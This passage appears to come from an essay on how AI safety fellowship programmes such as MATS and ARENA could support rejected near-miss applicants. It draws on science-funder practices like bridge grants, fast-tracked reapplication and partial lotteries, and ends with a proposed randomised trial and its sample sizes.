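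EPSRC's head at the time told Physics World that success rates had risen to 30% because there were fewer applications. With the same number of grants, a 35% drop in applications would by itself raise a 20% success rate to 31%, even if the funded research were no better. No independent evaluation of the policy seems to exist, so it isn't clear whether the scientists it restricted improved, left or went to other funders.

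The University of Cambridge (2023) told its researchers that EPSRC had paused the limit in May 2023, including for applicants already restricted by it. The pause was still in place in February 2026. EPSRC still rejects uninvited resubmissions. One reviewer it quotes advises scientists to write each proposal from scratch, even after a near miss.

Results from Canada suggest this advice could do harm. Wrightson, Lasinsky and colleagues (2024), in *What Factors are Important to the Success of Resubmitted Grant Applications*, studied over 20,000 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the country's main funder of health research. CIHR funded about 23% of resubmissions and 12% of new applications. The earlier version's rank and score were among the best predictors of whether a resubmission succeeded. Some of the gap must be due to selection, since people with very low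 scores have less reason to resubmit. But a near miss who has to start again may still be throwing away a good proposal.

AI safety programmes have less reason than the ERC to restrict who can reapply. At MATS, a language model does the early scoring, so one more weak application takes up little of a mentor's time. Applicants bear most of the burden, and honest advice can reduce it. MATS could urge near misses to apply to the next round and suggest that people who failed the first screen finish a new piece of research before reapplying. This would work like the ERC's waiting periods but leave the decision to applicants, who may know that they were wrongly screened out.

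### What science funders offer near misses

#### Bridge grants

A bridge grant keeps a promising project going while the scientist prepares another application. CIHR also runs "priority announcements", which give extra money to highly rated applications on particular topics. CIHR's *Congratulations to researchers funded in the Fall 2025 Project Grant competition* calls these bridge grants too. One listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records was worth $100,000 for a year. The Canadian Dermatology Foundation offers up to $100,000 with CIHR and expects recipients to use it to collect more data and resubmit.

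The chance of getting this help varies a lot. In autumn 2025, CIHR funded 421 of 3,101 applications in full, and CIHR's *Project Grant* results also include 83 priority grants worth $9.7 million but no grants under the name "bridge grant". In spring 2026 there were only 19 priority grants, according to CIHR. (A Vancouver research institute, VCHRI (2026), also reported nine bridge grants that spring. It may have confused them with CIHR's nine supplemental prizes, although CIHR's *Funding Decisions Notifications* do have an entry for bridge grants.)

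A full CIHR grant averages about $980,000, nearly as much as ten of these one-year awards. In the NIH study, a near miss caused about one extra person in eight to leave. If a bridge grant prevented all of those departures, the funder would spend $800,000 for each scientist it kept. It would also get eight scientist-years of extra work on good projects, which may justify the price, but retention alone probably wouldn't.

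There is little evidence that bridge grants keep people. Researchers who tested for the Matthew effect at six funders found a weaker effect at CIHR. They suggested bridge grants as one possible reason but didn't test this.

Estonia gives up to 18 months of funding to researchers who reach the ERC's second stage, get an A and still miss out on a Starting Grant. The Estonian Research Council is considering extending the scheme to applicants graded B. Its head reports in ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* that one recipient said they would definitely have left academia without the funding. This account is encouraging, but like the stories from NIH alumni, it can't show what most near misses would do.

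An AI safety version could be a few months' stipend for people on MATS's waiting list. Funders already support independent research, but a near miss has to write another application to get that money.

#### Fast-tracked reapplication

A fast track lets near misses skip part of the next round, and the six-funder researchers recommend it for highly ranked proposals. CIHR has done something similar within a single round, giving applications just below the line for its New Investigator Awards a second review. Western University in Canada runs its own programme, *CIHR Project Grant Reapplication*, for scientists whose rejected CIHR applications ranked at the 75th percentile or above. It supports each project only once, which stops it from becoming a permanent substitute for a grant.

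MATS could let rejected applicants whom a stream had ranked go straight to the streams the next time they apply. This would save them several hours of forms and tests, and stop an automatic score from eliminating someone a mentor had already judged acceptable. But the earlier judgment could be out of date, so it should probably expire after a year or so. It isn't clear whether anyone has measured how fast-tracking affects reapplication.

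#### Waiting lists

A waiting list is the easiest option, because the programme has already ranked the applicants. It can also lead to a place, because some selected applicants can't come, as happened at ARENA.

People on a waiting list may turn down other opportunities while they wait for a place that never opens. A programme can limit this harm by telling them how many people are ahead of them, how many places usually open and when the list closes.

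#### Lotteries near the line

In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the clearly best applications, reject the clearly weaker ones and draw lots among those they can't rank. Switzerland's national science funder and the British Academy have used versions of this, and the head of the Estonian Research Council told ERR News that funders across Europe are considering it.

A lottery doesn't create places either, but it lets a programme truthfully tell applicants who lose the draw that they were good enough to enter it and that chance decided the rest. This might discourage them less than an unexplained rejection, though this is a guess.

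Lotteries would also let programmes measure the effect of a fellowship, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. ARENA could run a lottery more easily than MATS, since ARENA chooses one class for a common course. MATS mentors want particular skills and might reasonably object to drawing lots for the people they will supervise, but they could still use a draw when they have no preference between two candidates.

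### Ideas from AI safety applicants

People who have been through AI safety applications have suggested several other ways to help near misses, but most were still only suggestions by late 2026.

| Idea | Status |
|---|---|
| Recommendation letters from the programme that rejected someone | Proposed, with no sign of a large programme adopting them |
| Referral to another programme | Happens occasionally, with the applicant's permission |
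| Shared database of applicants | In development, but not public as of September 2026 |
| Platform where applicants keep one profile and get recommendations | A basic mock-up |
| Convention for the best rejected applicants | An idea |
| Horizon's paid workshop and talent lists | Running |

#### Recommendation letters

The MATS fellow who found it hollow when programmes said they were "impressed" thinks programmes should back up the praise with a letter of recommendation. The letter would describe the applicant's strengths and main weaknesses, explain why there was no place, and recommend that other programmes fast-track the applicant. It would include the applicant's answers and the name of someone to contact. Programmes should send such a letter only if they are comfortable signing it.

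Writing a letter for each of the 63 people on MATS's waiting list would take about 32 hours, at half an hour each. The letters would be worth that time only if other programmes read them, so the fellow suspects that only large programmes such as MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program could start the practice.

The letter would probably help, because references from people in the field seem to count at MATS and many newcomers have nobody to ask for one. The programme could give the letter to applicants and let them decide whether to use it. That avoids most data protection problems, but some applicants would hide a letter that was frank about their weaknesses.

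#### Referrals

A programme could also refer a rejected applicant directly to another programme. The rejection-letter comparison argues that if programmes trust each other's graduates, they should trust each other's near misses. This goes a little too far, because a mentor has watched a graduate work for months, while a near miss may have had only one interview and a work test. The comparison also says that busy hiring managers probably wouldn't have time for referrals, and that people tailor their applications, which makes it hard to see where else they would fit.

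Referrals are limited mainly because most well-known programmes are already full. If MATS refers ten people to Astra and Astra takes two of them, two other applicants lose their places. Referrals help more when the receiving programme has spare places. Some SPAR projects attract very few applicants, so SPAR might place more people by referring good candidates between its own projects.

#### A shared database

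A shared database would let programmes check whether another programme had considered an applicant a near miss or thought they had applied to the wrong track. This could save a lot of duplicated reviewing. One applicant who had ticked every box allowing organisations to share their data said that doing so had led to invitations to apply for jobs.

A shared database carries the same risk that Ávila saw in shared work tests, that a single bad result would follow an applicant everywhere. Programmes in the UK or the European Union would also need a legal basis for sharing the records, such as the applicant's consent. A safer database would include only near misses whom a programme wanted to recommend. It would let them see their entries, and it would delete each entry after a year.

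#### Events and talent lists

Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington, does the most for applicants it turns away. It invites the best applicants rejected from its career accelerator to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses. They also get $400 of credit for application reviews and a place on its talent lists. This costs far more than a letter, but it gives them contacts and makes them visible to employers. Horizon doesn't appear to have published what happened to them afterwards.

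Someone inspired by Horizon's workshop suggested a convention where near misses from many programmes could meet organisations that might take them, but admitted it could be "a very dumb idea" and wasn't sure that either side would want to come. An online version with short conversations would test this with little effort. The invitations should probably go to people who have nearly got into something recently, because employers won't come twice if they meet nobody they could hire.

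### Is it right to keep them?

The case for keeping near misses is that helping them takes unusually few resources. Programmes have already spent hours assessing them, and some mentors wanted to work with them. If such a person leaves the field after one unlucky round, that assessment is wasted, and the field may later spend more to find and train someone no better. AI safety programmes have also been growing, so someone turned away this year may be useful next year.

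The opposing argument is that the field doesn't have enough places for them. MATS's summer 2026 round turned away about three late-stage applicants for every offer it made. An invented example shows what could happen if all such people stayed. Suppose there are 100 new near misses each year and 30 later openings for them, and that everyone keeps trying:

| Year | Near misses looking for a place | Openings | Chance of getting one |
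|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 170 | 30 | 18% |
| 3 | 240 | 30 | 13% |

After three years, 210 people are still waiting, even though retention looks like a success each year because nobody has left. They may be living on savings or turning down good jobs. If the shortage is of mentors and research jobs, funding new mentors or organisations would help more than improving rejection letters.

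This argument is convincing for people who would have to wait years, but weaker for someone who could join another programme within a few months, especially if they can keep their current job until then. Programmes should therefore help near misses find a place soon, and help those who don't find one to leave on good terms. A job in policy, biosecurity or security at a technology company may be more useful than another year of applications, and people who take one can come back later.

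A programme should judge its efforts by how many rejected applicants are doing useful work, in AI safety or elsewhere, and whether they think its advice helped them get there, rather than by how many apply again.

### What programmes would need to record

The selection analysis at MATS recommends recording each returning applicant's earlier cohort and result. A programme that keeps its old applications can look these up without asking the applicant.

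For each applicant, a useful record would include:

- the round, track and stage they reached
- their scores, and whether any mentor had wanted them
- the main reason for the rejection, if there was one
- the letter or help they received
- the date and outcome of any later application

The programme would also need to find out what everyone was doing one and three years later, including people who never applied again. It could see after one year who had found another place, and after three whether they had stayed and whether the people who left had found work they valued.

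The programme needn't trace all 2,077 applicants. If staff traced a random sample of 300 and found 30% working in AI safety, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Tracing a sample is better than emailing everyone and hearing mostly from people whose careers have gone well. Programmes could ask for permission to follow up on the application form, and use public profiles for people who don't reply.

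### A trial with near misses

Programmes will give the most help to the people they like best, so records alone can't show which practice works. Random assignment fixes this. A trial could randomly split everyone who reached a late stage without getting an offer into two groups. One would get the usual letter, while the other would get a letter saying how close they came, a recommendation they could send elsewhere and a fast track into the next round.

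The main outcome could be whether someone was working or training in AI safety a year later. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share still in the field after the usual letter and p₂ is the share after the extra help. If p₁ is 40% and p₂ is 50%, the formula gives 385 people per group, or 770 altogether. The 40% is a guess, since nobody has published the real figure. The table shows how many rounds the size of MATS's summer 2026 round it would take to detect effects of different sizes.

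| Share still in the field | People needed | Rounds, using all 393 late-stage rejections | Rounds, using only the 63 on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 45% | 3,062 | 8 | 49 |
| 40% → 50% | 770 | 2 | 13 |
| 40% → 60% | 190 | 1 | 4 |

If the programme loses track of one person in ten, the number of people needed in the middle row rises to 856, which requires a third round. Anyone who is rejected twice should stay in their original group and count only once. Several programmes could run the trial together to finish sooner, as long as each divided its own applicants at random.

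A small trial would be enough to test an expensive offer that ought to have a large effect, such as a six-month stipend, but would probably not detect the effect of a slightly kinder letter. If a programme has only enough stipends or workshop places for half its near misses, drawing lots is also a fair way to decide who gets them.

The trial could still exaggerate the benefit to the field. If a fast track helps one near miss take a place that another would have got, the first group does better and the second does worse, but no more people enter AI safety. The researchers should count how many people in the first group found work or training outside the programmes with a fixed number of places. They should also choose the main outcome before the trial starts, so they can't pick whichever result looks best after three years.
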